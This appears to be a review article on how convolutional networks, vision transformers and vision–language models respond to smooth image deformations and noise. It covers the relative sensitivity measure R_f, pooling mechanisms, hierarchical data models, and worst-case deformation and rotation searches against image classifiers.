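The architectures in these comparisons differ in depth, number of parameters and normalisation, among other things, so an improvement in design could lower both the error and R_f without one causing the other. Tomasini and colleagues suggest that a network can discard the exact positions of features more effectively if it has first extracted the right features, and that this may explain the strong correlation. Petrini came to a similar view from preliminary work on artificial data, where networks learned to ignore small displacements together with other irrelevant differences. Insensitivity to deformations would then be a sign of a good internal representation.

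A direct test would change only R_f in one architecture and measure the effect on the error. The closest experiment used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Petrini and colleagues trained ResNet18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with random shifts of 4 pixels, and with random deformations from the maximum-entropy distribution. They averaged the results over five training runs.

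The deformations had a temperature of 0.01 and a cut-off of c = 1. Taken literally, this cut-off excludes every mode, because even the broadest has i² + j² = 2. The deformations presumably used only that broadest mode. On a picture 32 pixels wide, it would move the centre by about 3.2 pixels and the average point by 1.6, which is much stronger than the deformations in the test.

Training on deformed pictures lowered R_f, as expected, but the differences between the three methods were small. ResNet18 also reached a low R_f without the random shifts and horizontal flips that Petrini and colleagues normally used in training. It must therefore have learned most of its relative insensitivity from the original pictures rather than from these alterations.

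The experiment provides little evidence on whether lowering R_f lowers the test error, because the published comparison gives R_f for the three methods but not their test errors. Petrini later wrote that training on these deformations had not improved generalisation more than standard augmentation. This doesn't support a causal link, but it isn't strong evidence against one either. If augmentation cut R_f by 20%, the error would fall by about a tenth according to the fitted curve, for example from 5% to 4.5%. Such a small gain is easy to miss, and a side effect of the training could cancel it.

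In the shallow fully connected networks, letting the first layer adapt increased sensitivity to deformations and often reduced accuracy compared with lazy training. This is consistent with sensitivity to deformations causing errors. But the two kinds of training differ in everything the first layer learns, so another difference could explain the lower accuracy.

### Training on noisy pictures

Perhaps accurate networks are sensitive to noise only because nothing in their training discouraged it. Benchmark pictures are fairly clean, so reacting to noise has no obvious downside. If that is the reason, R_f might stop being useful on noisier data.

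Tomasini and colleagues tested this by adding white noise to the CIFAR-10 training pictures and training a range of architectures at several noise levels. The test error still rose with D_f and especially with R_f, and still fell as G_f increased. Using clean training pictures therefore does not fully explain these relationships, at least for the small amounts of noise in this experiment.

The same researchers found the pattern in an artificial task. Each picture contains two bright pixels on an empty background, and the network must decide whether they are more or less than a set distance apart (14 pixels in this comparison). No pair's distance is very close to the threshold, so moving a pixel slightly never changes the correct answer. Across many architectures, the error again rose with D_f, fell with G_f and correlated best with R_f. So the pattern doesn't depend on some peculiarity of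 photographs, but this too is a comparison between architectures.

### Steep gradients near class boundaries

Petrini and colleagues argue that a good classifier is sensitive to noise because it needs steep gradients near class boundaries. On this view, this sensitivity is a side effect of accurate boundaries and does not itself help with classification.

The stripe model shows how ignoring irrelevant changes could lead to such gradients. Two training points on opposite sides of a boundary, with correct outputs of −1 and +1, might differ by 0.1 in the informative coordinate and by 5 in the others. A network that ignores the other coordinates has to raise its output by 2 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 20. A network that uses all the coordinates can spread the same rise over a distance of 5, with a slope of only 0.4.

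The steep slope is also more useful. The first network's output does not depend on the other coordinates, so the slope it learned from these two points extends along the entire boundary. It will correctly classify new points near the boundary even if they are far from any training example. The second network has learned very little outside the region between the two points. In images, deformations would take the place of the uninformative coordinates. A network that ignores them can find a sharp boundary from fewer examples, which lowers its error and raises its G_f.

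This account remains an interpretation, however. Nobody has measured the gradients at the class boundaries of these 15 networks and compared them with R_f. Networks with a low R_f have a high G_f partly by construction, since G_f is the denominator of R_f. Petrini writes that no theory yet explains the correlation with test error or predicts how many pictures a network needs to learn the invariance.

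If accurate networks are more sensitive to noise, this matters to users whatever the cause, because a grainy picture may change an accurate network's output more than a less accurate network's.

### Vision transformers and vision–language models

The architectures in the 2021 comparison date from 1989 to 2019, and all are convolutional except the fully connected ones. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across all of them. Vision–language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about a picture. There seems to be no published measurement of R_f on either kind of model from 2025 or 2026, although one could be in an appendix. Recent studies have tested these models with other transformations and other measures.

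*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing random smooth deformations. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested the representations of six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families under nine ways of altering a picture, including an elastic distortion they call elastic blurring. They applied each alteration at five equally spaced strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting representations.

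The vision transformers had a smaller radius than ResNets of similar size from the same family for all nine alterations and on all three datasets, but the comparison covers only two pairs of CLIP models. Unlike R_f, the radius depends on the most extreme of the five versions rather than their average, so it is closer to a worst-case measure. Gaussian noise is among the nine alterations, but its strength was not matched to that of the elastic distortion, so dividing one radius by the other would not give R_f.

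Studies of vision–language models have mostly used simple geometric changes. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each picture. They shifted it sideways by multiples of 4 pixels, up to 16, wrapping the lost pixels around to the other side. They also padded or cropped it by similar amounts, shrank it to 90%, rotated it by 30 degrees either way, and wrote distracting text across it. They counted how often the model's answer to a question changed.

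In five openly available models, sideways shifts changed 4% to 8% of the answers on average, but at least one of the tested shifts changed the answer for 11% to 24% of the pictures. The corresponding rates were 8% and 19% for GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and 7% and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these two models were tested on only 560 pictures. Some models shrink the picture before processing it, which may make a shift of several pixels smaller. When LLaVA-1.5 reduces a picture from 1,024 to 336 pixels, a 4-pixel shift becomes about 1.3 pixels.

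Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers are more often correct. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 79% of all questions correctly, and 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every change to the picture. These stable cases made up about 71% of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest. The link between R_f and test error is similar, but it holds across different models rather than across questions put to one model. A simple explanation is that answers change more easily when the model's confidence is low, and stability did correlate with confidence at 0.76.

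*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, February 2026) reports similar tests on the Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families, using circular shifts, padding and cropping, scaling, rotation, and overlays of text or empty boxes. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, shifts changed 6.2% of the answers and affected 16.8% of the pictures at least once. They turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so comparing accuracy before and after would have missed nearly all of the changes.

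Wani and colleagues came closest to measuring D_f. They compared how much altering an image changed the model's internal representation with how much the representations of unrelated pictures differ. Small geometric changes moved the representation much less than switching to an unrelated picture. In the smallest model, overlaid text could move it almost as far as switching pictures, even when the model's answer stayed the same. The study does not include a control with noise of matched size, so R_f cannot be calculated from this comparison.

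They also found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable, and sometimes less stable. This may not contradict the relation from 2021, which concerns sensitivity to deformations relative to noise. The more accurate networks on CIFAR-10 were also more sensitive to small changes in general, and larger vision–language models could likewise have both steeper gradients and a lower R_f. The new results lack a noise control, so they don't show whether the relation holds for these models.

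How stable a model looks also depends on the output examined. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of marking which object each part of a picture belongs to. After transforming a picture, the researchers reversed the transformation on the model's features before passing them to a simple classifier. The overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.762 for the original pictures and 0.760 after a circular shift, but only 0.476 for pictures turned upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Although shifts hardly affected segmentation, even a random one-pixel shift sometimes changed DINOv2's result in the retrieval test by Shifman and Weiss. Retrieval is much more sensitive to small changes in the representation because it depends on which of many similar pictures is nearest, while segmentation averages over many positions.

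| Study | Models | Changes to the picture | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise, glass blur | Spread of the representation over five strengths |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-Vision, InternVL, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Circular sideways shifts, padding and cropping, scaling, rotation by 30 degrees, overlaid text | Changed answers |
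| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, Gemma, LLaVA | Circular shifts, padding and cropping, scaling, rotation, overlaid text and boxes | Changed answers and change in the representation |
| *What DINO saw* | DINOv2 and two variants | Upside-down flip, circular shift, quarter turn | Accuracy of segmentation |

The definition of R_f is not restricted to convolutional networks. Testing an open model such as DINOv2 using the standard protocol with 500 pictures takes 1,500 runs of the model, one for each original, deformed and noisy picture. Models that return only text are harder to test, because R_f is computed from numerical outputs, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

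## How trained networks become insensitive to deformations

Convolutional networks become insensitive to deformations largely because training turns many of their filters into local averages, which blur the exact position of a feature. Experiments on trained networks show this fairly directly, and a short calculation shows why the same averaging makes a network more sensitive to noise. It is less clear why training on labelled images produces such filters and how many images it takes, and the best answers so far come from artificial data.

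### Spatial and channel pooling

Each layer of a convolutional network holds several grids of numbers, called channels. To compute one channel of the next layer, the network slides a small filter over every channel of the current layer and adds up the results. It then usually sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Because the filter is the same at every position, shifting the input by one place shifts the new channel by one place. The new channel still contains information about position, so it is not yet invariant to shifts.

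Spatial pooling removes some of this information by averaging over nearby positions. For example, shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by one position gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The squared distance between the two rows is 2, which is twice the squared length of either. Replacing each value by the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 and 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. The squared distance is now two thirds of the squared length. A network can do this without a dedicated layer by using a filter with equal weights.

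Channel pooling adds up channels whose filters are transformed copies of one another. Suppose one filter responds to vertical edges and another to edges tilted ten degrees from vertical. If a vertical edge tilts that much, the response moves from the first channel to the second, and their sum barely changes. Tomasini and colleagues point out that near any pixel, a smooth displacement field is approximately a shift plus rotation, stretching and shear. Spatial pooling can reduce sensitivity to the shift, and channel pooling can reduce sensitivity to the rest if the network has learned suitably transformed copies of its filters.

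### Networks with and without pooling layers

Early convolutional networks had pooling layers between the convolutions, partly to make the networks tolerate small distortions. Many later designs dropped these layers and classified just as well or better. Ruderman and colleagues used random deformations, generated from a grid of control points, to test whether networks without pooling are less stable. On ImageNet, they compared a network with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, with one that uses a learned filter instead. On CIFAR-10, they compared five ways of downsampling the feature maps.

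Before training, the networks with max pooling were clearly less sensitive to deformations. After training, the difference had almost disappeared at every layer, and sensitivity had gone up in the networks with pooling. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling layers provide too much stability at the start and that training has to undo some of it. But they had no noise control, so part of the increase may reflect a stronger response to any small change.

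The networks without pooling layers became stable to deformations by learning smoother filters. Ruderman and colleagues measured smoothness by summing the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. A filter with equal weights scores 0, and a random 3 × 3 filter scores about 1.87. Training made the filters smoother in every architecture, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

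Two further experiments support the idea that smoother filters help make networks stable to deformation. In the first, blurring the random filters of an untrained network made it more stable, and more blur had a larger effect. The second used artificial tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single handwritten digit. Networks learned smoother filters when the deformations within a class were stronger.

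The labels also affect how sensitive each layer becomes. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, different architectures ended up with very different patterns of sensitivity across their layers, so the pictures alone are not enough to make networks converge on similar patterns.

Built-in pooling may still help when training images are scarce. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, 2026) extends max pooling from shifts to small affine transformations, such as rotations and stretches. In synthetic experiments with limited data, networks with this pooling did better than ordinary convolutional networks trained on transformed copies of the images.

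### Separating the two kinds of pooling

The sensitivities D_k, G_k and R_k of layer k are defined like D_f, G_f and R_f, but with the layer's values in place of the network's output. Petrini and colleagues found that R_k was close to 1 at every depth before training. In trained networks, R_k fell steadily from layer to layer, so no single layer is responsible for the insensitivity to deformations.

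Tomasini and colleagues tested how much of this fall comes from spatial pooling by randomly shuffling the connections between the channels of successive layers while leaving the filters unchanged. The shuffle destroys channel pooling, which depends on adding particular channels together, but preserves spatial pooling, which happens within each filter. R_k would stay the same after the shuffle if the networks used only spatial pooling, and would stop falling with depth if they used only channel pooling. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, R_k still fell after the shuffle, but less than before, so both kinds of pooling contribute. The split is only approximate, because shuffling also scrambles the features that later layers receive.

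To find where spatial pooling takes place, Tomasini and colleagues wrote each 3 × 3 filter as a sum of nine patterns, from a constant one to a fine chequerboard, and measured the strength of each. In VGG11, which has eight convolutional layers, training on CIFAR-10 strengthened the broad patterns in layers 2 to 6 but not in the other three. The gap between the original and shuffled networks widened mainly in layers 1, 7 and 8, as expected if those layers rely on channel pooling.

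On ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first. This difference between the datasets may come from image size. In a standard VGG11, an image 32 pixels wide shrinks to 2 × 2 positions by the last two convolutional layers, which leaves almost nothing to average. The first layer probably stays sharp because detecting edges requires subtracting neighbouring values.

More recent measurements also show that position information fades gradually. *SEIS* (2026) gives each layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51 over the depth of the network, while invariance appeared only in late layers and reached 0.14 at the output. EfficientNet-B0 had the highest invariance among the convolutional networks, at 0.28.

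### A task that needs only spatial pooling

Classifying photographs requires both kinds of pooling, so Tomasini and colleagues designed tasks for which spatial pooling is enough. In the first, the two-pixel task, images are classified by whether two bright pixels are closer together than a set distance. Averaging over a window about that wide works, because the average depends on whether the window contains one bright pixel or both.

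Trained networks learned this solution. Shuffling their channels left the sensitivities almost unchanged, so channel pooling contributed very little. In the first seven layers of the VGG networks, the constant pattern grew far stronger than the other eight, which means these layers had come to compute averages.

### Why repeated averaging lowers D and raises G

The task is simple enough that Tomasini and colleagues can calculate how the sensitivities change with depth. They assume that each of the early layers acts as a single channel whose filter has equal positive weights and no bias (a constant that the layer adds to every value). They use a row of L pixels instead of a square picture. All the values are zero or positive, so ReLU has no effect on the clean picture, and they can follow each bright pixel separately.

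Suppose the filter averages three neighbouring values. At each layer, a third of the brightness at any position moves left, a third stays and a third moves right, so the brightness spreads like a random walk. After a large number of layers k, it forms a bell curve whose width is proportional to √k. This width is A_k, the stretch of input that a unit effectively averages. The sensitivity to a one-pixel move follows in five steps, where ~ means "proportional to".

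1. The total brightness is constant and covers about A_k positions, so the height of the curve is ~ 1/A_k.
2. Its squared length is the number of positions times the squared height, A_k × 1/A_k² = 1/A_k.
3. Moving the curve by one position changes each value by about the slope of the curve, which is height divided by width, or 1/A_k².
4. The squared change is therefore ~ A_k × 1/A_k⁴ = 1/A_k³.
5. Two unrelated pictures have their bright pixels in different places, so the squared distance between them is proportional to the squared length in step 2. Dividing step 4 by step 2 gives D_k ~ A_k⁻².

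Noise behaves differently because of ReLU. Let the noise have mean zero and standard deviation σ at each pixel. Without ReLU, averaging about A_k independent values would reduce the variance to about σ²/A_k. The squared length of the noise over the whole row would then fall as 1/A_k, as fast as that of the bright spot, so G_k would stay constant.

ReLU removes the negative half of the noise wherever the picture is dark, which is almost everywhere. The remaining noise has a positive mean of about 0.4σ. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations around this mean but cannot reduce the mean. The noise becomes a faint, uniform background whose squared length does not depend on depth, while the squared length of the spot shrinks as 1/A_k. The ratio of the background's squared length to the spot's is G_k ~ A_k, and dividing the two sensitivities gives R_k ~ A_k⁻³.

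These rules hold well even after a few layers. The next table gives exact values for a filter with three equal weights, where A_k is the standard deviation of the curve. The G_k column counts only the even glow.

| Layers k | Width A_k, pixels | D_k | G_k relative to layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 0.088 | 2.8 |

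From layer 2 to layer 8 the width doubles, D_k falls by a factor of 3.6 and G_k nearly doubles.

Tomasini and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with 12 layers and 1,000 channels per layer. The networks were trained on only 48 examples and made no test errors. Training changed the average filter in the first layer from about (0.01, 0.00, −0.01) to (0.29, 0.26, 0.29). D_k and G_k did not change with depth before training, but afterwards they followed the predicted powers of A_k through most of the network.

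The test of G_k was less direct than that of D_k. Tomasini and colleagues set the noise's negative values to zero before adding it, because ordinary noise did not yet follow the predicted law at these depths. They also trained the networks for 500 times as long as they needed to fit the examples, with a penalty on large weights, which favours simple solutions such as equal weights. A network could also use a negative bias to cancel the uniform positive signal that pooling produces from the noise. The accumulation of noise is therefore not an unavoidable result of pooling, although training on clean pictures gives a network no reason to learn such a bias.

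### Layers that skip positions

Many networks apply a filter only at every second or third position, a spacing known as the stride. If the stride equals the filter size F, the filters don't overlap and each layer divides the number of positions by F. After k layers, each unit adds up a separate block of A_k = F^k pixels. Tomasini and colleagues pair this design with a second task, which divides the row into fixed blocks and has the network decide whether both bright pixels lie in the same block.

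Moving a bright pixel by one position now changes layer k only if the pixel crosses into another block. For blocks of 32 pixels, this happens in one move out of 32. The sensitivity to deformations is therefore D_k ~ A_k⁻¹. It falls more slowly than without stride because all of a pixel's brightness shifts to the new block at once, whereas with overlapping averages it shifts gradually.

For noise, each unit sums A_k positive values, so its total scales as A_k and its square as A_k². With L/A_k units, the squared length is ~ L·A_k. The spot keeps its brightness, so G_k ~ A_k as before, and R_k ~ A_k⁻². Trained networks with seven layers and F = 2 matched these predictions.

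Stride therefore gives less stability for the same width, but the width grows much faster with depth. Five layers with F = 2 cover a block of 32 pixels. Without stride, a network with filters of size three would need about 128 layers to spread a pixel's influence equally far, as measured by the standard deviation.

### The stripe model and the number of examples

The pooling calculation describes a trained network. The stripe model, in which a single coordinate determines the class, shows how a network can learn to ignore irrelevant changes during training. The simplest version in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) has a single stripe. A point belongs to one class if its first coordinate lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and to the other otherwise.

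Before training, the weights of the hidden units point in all directions. If training lets them adapt, they turn towards the informative coordinate, because each update adds the error times the coordinate, averaged over the training examples. These products tend to have the same sign for the informative coordinate, while for an irrelevant one they mostly cancel, leaving a sampling error of about 1/√P for P examples.

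To see the effect on R_f, suppose the output depends on the informative coordinate with weight 1 and on 29 others with weight ε each. Noise of length r in the 29 irrelevant coordinates changes the weighted sum by a mean square of r²ε². Noise of the same length in all 30 changes it by r²(1 + 29ε²)/30. The ratio is

R_f = 30ε²/(1 + 29ε²),

which is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 30ε² when ε is small. Since ε ~ 1/√P, this gives R_f ~ 1/P. For ε = 0.1 the ratio is 0.23, and with a hundred times as many examples it is 0.003.

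The stripe model is only loosely comparable to images, because its irrelevant coordinates are the same for every example. In a photograph, moving a dog's ear changes the pixels around the ear, and in the next photograph the ear is somewhere else, so a network cannot safely ignore any fixed set of pixel combinations. This may be why the shallow fully connected networks in Petrini's thesis did badly with smooth deformations, although they could learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates.

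### Sparse hierarchical data

Tomasini and Wyart created artificial data that resemble images more closely in this respect. Their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model builds each example from parts, and each part from smaller parts, with empty space between them. It extends the Random Hierarchy Model of Cagnetta and colleagues, which has no empty space.

A small example has two classes and two levels of rules. Capital letters stand for large parts, and lowercase letters stand for the features that the network takes as input.

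| Symbol | May produce |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or BC |
| Class 2 | BA or CC |
| A | ab or ca |
| B | bc or aa |
| C | bb or ac |

Class 1 might produce AB. If A then produces ab and B produces bc, the input is abbc. The pairs ab and ca are synonyms because both stand for A, so cabc also belongs to class 1.

To add empty space, Tomasini and Wyart give every feature a small cell with s₀ blank places. With s₀ = 1, each symbol takes one of two places, and AB can become A··B, where a dot marks a blank. At the next level, a blank produces four blanks, and A produces a and b with one blank each, for example a·b· or ·ab·. The full input has 16 places and could be

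a·b· ···· ···· ·b·c.

Moving the first b one place to the right leaves the class unchanged. Moving B at the upper level, which shifts its b and c together by four places, also preserves the class. Like a smooth deformation, these moves can shift nearby features together and never change the features' order.

The network has to learn from the labels which inputs are equivalent. In the example, an A in the first half occurs only in class 1, a B there occurs equally often in both classes, and a C there occurs only in class 2. With two synonyms and four arrangements of blanks, A has eight forms, and in the first half all eight predict the label equally well. A network that groups inputs by how well they predict each class will therefore put these eight together, and it doesn't need to learn the synonyms first and the shifts later.

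### Learning the shifts and the hierarchy together

Tomasini and Wyart tested this idea by training networks on different amounts of data. They measured the second layer's normalised sensitivities to random allowed shifts and to randomly exchanged synonyms. For each, they recorded the training-set size at which the sensitivity fell below a threshold, and compared it with the size at which the test error fell to 10%.

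The three sizes agreed closely as Tomasini and Wyart varied the number of levels, synonyms and blanks. This was true for convolutional networks, locally connected networks (which use a separate filter at every position) and fully connected networks. The curves for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet also fell together. The thresholds differed between measures, and the researchers tuned them to the shape of the curves. The exact match therefore depends partly on the choice of thresholds, but that choice cannot easily explain why the three sizes change together across so many tasks.

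The training-set size at which a convolutional network learns the task is

P* ≈ C₁ (s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L,

where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms per symbol, L the number of levels and C₁ a constant. For ten classes, ten synonyms and three levels, the product is 10,000 without blanks, 40,000 with one blank per feature and 90,000 with two. If each symbol produces s features, the input has d = (s(s₀ + 1))^L places. Both m^L and d grow exponentially with the number of levels, so P* grows only as a power of d and the network avoids the curse of dimensionality.

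For locally connected networks, the factor (s₀ + 1)² becomes (s₀ + 1)^L, and the constant also grows with s and L. Each weight in the first layer is connected to a single location in the input, which contains a feature in only one out of (s₀ + 1)^L examples, so the network needs that many times more data. A convolutional filter learns from many locations and should need less, but Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for why the exponent is 2. The main experiments used two or three levels, and the factors are identical for two levels, so the evidence for the difference comes from the three-level tasks.

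The model suggests that test error and stability to deformations are related because a network becomes both accurate and stable when it has enough data to identify the parts. But the model measures stability with D_f, which tracks test error on CIFAR-10 much less closely than R_f does, and it makes no prediction about noise. The pooling calculation fills that gap by explaining why G_f rises, but it assumes a much simpler task. Nobody has combined the two into one model that predicts R_f.

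The artificial features also jump between discrete places and keep their exact shape, while a real deformation bends and tilts features. The artificial data therefore contain no tilted or stretched features on which channel pooling could act, although VGG11 clearly uses channel pooling on photographs. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the prediction about synonyms on photographs because they had no way to replace one low-level feature with an equivalent one. They suggest using diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Adding some noise to a photograph and removing it again can change the small features while keeping the large ones.

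### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves the sample-size formula for the original Random Hierarchy Model, which has no blanks. It shows that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. The proof assumes that the designer knows how many features each symbol produces and sets the filters to match. In the sparse model, blanks appear in variable places, so the network must also learn the boundaries between features, and the proof doesn't extend directly.

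*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes the original model's assumption of a fixed tree. This brings the theory closer to data in which a part can appear in different places, although the paper is motivated by language rather than images.

Diffusion models seem to learn the hierarchy in a similar way, without class labels. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) also explains their learning as grouping synonyms by shared correlations. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the number of examples they need grows roughly as m^(L+1) in experiments with two levels, a factor of m more than for classification. Their hidden layers also become less sensitive to synonym exchanges as the training set grows. These experiments do not test shifts.

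Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculate the benefit of using the same filter at every position. They train a convolutional and a locally connected network to imitate a fixed convolutional network, with a new random input at every step. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional network moves along it faster by a factor equal to the number of positions.

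Correlations between positions, which are strong in photographs, can reduce this advantage. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate to the length of training, the locally connected network had the lower error early on, but the convolutional one did better later. The gap between the two formulas of the sparse model could therefore differ for real images. Mori and Weber's inputs contain no deformations, however, so the calculation applies to learning speed and not to D_f.

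Transformers may rely on a different mechanism. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studied small transformers trained on shifted copies of three-dimensional shapes. In the first block, the attention step (which combines information from different parts of the input) subtracted features that move with the object. The attention patterns in the second block hardly depended on the object's position. Subtracting an object's position removes a common shift without blurring, so the rule that noise sensitivity grows with the width of the average need not apply to these networks. But a smooth deformation moves each part of an object by a different amount, so subtracting a single position cannot remove it.

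## How typical deformations differ from worst-case ones

A network that hardly responds to random deformations can still misclassify an image when the deformation is chosen to cause an error. Petrini and colleagues measured a low relative sensitivity in trained networks, including ResNet101. Yet a search over deformations can make a ResNet101 misclassify nearly every ImageNet picture it would otherwise get right, with a maximum displacement that averages about 0.6 pixels across pictures. Both results can hold because a deformation can vary in many independent ways. A random draw spreads its movement over all of them, while a search concentrates it on the combination that changes the output most.

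### Searching along the gradient

Let m be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. It is negative as long as the network gets the picture right, and the search has to raise it to zero. A small displacement changes the brightness at s by about −τ(s)·∇x(s), so

m(τx) ≈ m(x) + Σ h(s)·τ(s), with h(s) = −(∂m/∂x(s)) ∇x(s),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The arrow h(s) is long where the picture has an edge and the network is sensitive to the brightness of that pixel. In a flat patch of sky, ∇x is zero and moving the content has no effect.

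Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, built a search algorithm on this approximation:

1. Compute h for one or more wrong labels.
2. Blur h with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ pixels, and call the result α.
3. Blur α once more and multiply it by |m|/Σ|α(s)|². According to the approximation, this field raises m exactly to zero.
4. Among the wrong labels, choose the one whose field has the smallest maximum displacement, and deform the picture with that field.
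5. Repeat from step 1 with the deformed picture until the label changes.

Without the blur, the field is h times |m|/Σ|h(s)|². For three pixels in a row with h = (2, 1, 0) and m = −2.5, the squares of h add up to 5, so the content moves by 1, 0.5 and 0 pixels, and the predicted rise in m is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Alaifari and colleagues attacked two small convolutional networks on MNIST and two large pretrained ones on ImageNet. An attack on a correctly classified image succeeded if the label changed and no point moved by more than 3 pixels. They used a blur of σ = ½ on MNIST and σ = 1 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the search considered only the second most probable label.

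| Network | Accuracy before the attack, % | Successful attacks, % | Largest displacement, pixels (mean) | Steps (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.0 | 99.9 | 1.20 | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.9 | 99.5 | 1.08 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.6 | 98.9 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0 | 99.8 | 0.56 | 4.2 |

In a worst-case deformation on ImageNet, even the point that moves furthest usually moves less than one pixel, the average displacement in the standard random test. But worst-case fields are much rougher than random ones. With a blur of σ = 1 pixel, they can change direction within a few pixels, while the finest half-wave in a random field with c = 30 is about 7 pixels long on a picture 224 pixels wide. Smoother worst-case fields are less effective. When Alaifari and colleagues widened the blur from 1 to 8 pixels on Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 98.9% to 67.5% and the mean largest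 displacement rose from 0.60 to 1.17 pixels. They think the 3-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth fields, since a broad bend of 4 pixels can be just as hard to see.

ADef limits the displacement but not its gradient, so the deformation can fold the image. On MNIST, some attacks also start to change the digit itself. In one example, the top of a 4 curves inwards until the digit looks more like a 9, so classifying it as a 9 is not entirely wrong.

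Two other methods measure how far one has to transform a picture before the classifier's label changes. Manitest (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest such transformation and uses its size to compare architectures and training procedures. ManiFool (Kanbak and colleagues, 2018) follows the gradient and measures size as the length of a path through the set of transformed pictures. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) doubt that ManiFool reliably gets close to the smallest transformation, because gradient searches did badly in their experiments.

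### Rotations and shifts, where the worst case can be checked

A search over smooth deformations can miss the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by using transformations with only three parameters: a rotation of up to 30 degrees, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width in each direction. They could then try all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts on every test picture.

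They compared the grid with three tests that need less computation. One applies a single random transformation. Another applies ten and counts the picture as correct only if the network classifies all ten correctly. The third follows the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) with respect to the three parameters for 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The networks marked "augmented" were trained on pictures randomly rotated and shifted within the same range.

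| Network | Unchanged | One random draw | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 66.1 | 32.9 |

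The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 61% of pictures correctly after a random transformation, but only 3% correctly under every transformation on the grid. Taking the worst of ten random transformations for each picture closes much of this gap. On CIFAR-10, the 200-step gradient search lowered accuracy no more than a single random transformation did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low, so a search that only climbs usually stops at a low one. MNIST had fewer peaks, but large flat regions gave the search no direction to follow.

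Failures are concentrated in certain pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 39% chance of failing at each draw, fewer than 1% would survive ten draws, but 20% did. Some pictures must therefore fail under many transformations and others under very few. Engstrom and colleagues observed this directly by counting how many grid points made each picture fail. Most pictures failed at only a few, but a significant fraction failed on at least a fifth of the grid.

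Content lost at the edge of the frame is not the main cause of the damage. Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and retrained the networks on these padded pictures. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Unfamiliar black borders can't explain these failures either, as one could argue they do in the early small-shift experiments, because the networks had trained with them.

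### What random augmentation leaves undone

Training on random transformations raised accuracy on the grid by 70 points on MNIST and 56 on CIFAR-10, but by less than 3 on ImageNet. After this training, CIFAR-10 accuracy was still much lower on the grid (59%) than on one random draw (91%). Engstrom and colleagues did not test why.

A likely reason is that random augmentation minimises the average loss. A picture that fails at 8 of the 775 grid points adds only about 1% of an error to the average, but it counts as a complete failure in the worst-case grid test. Removing the last few failures therefore does little to reduce the loss.

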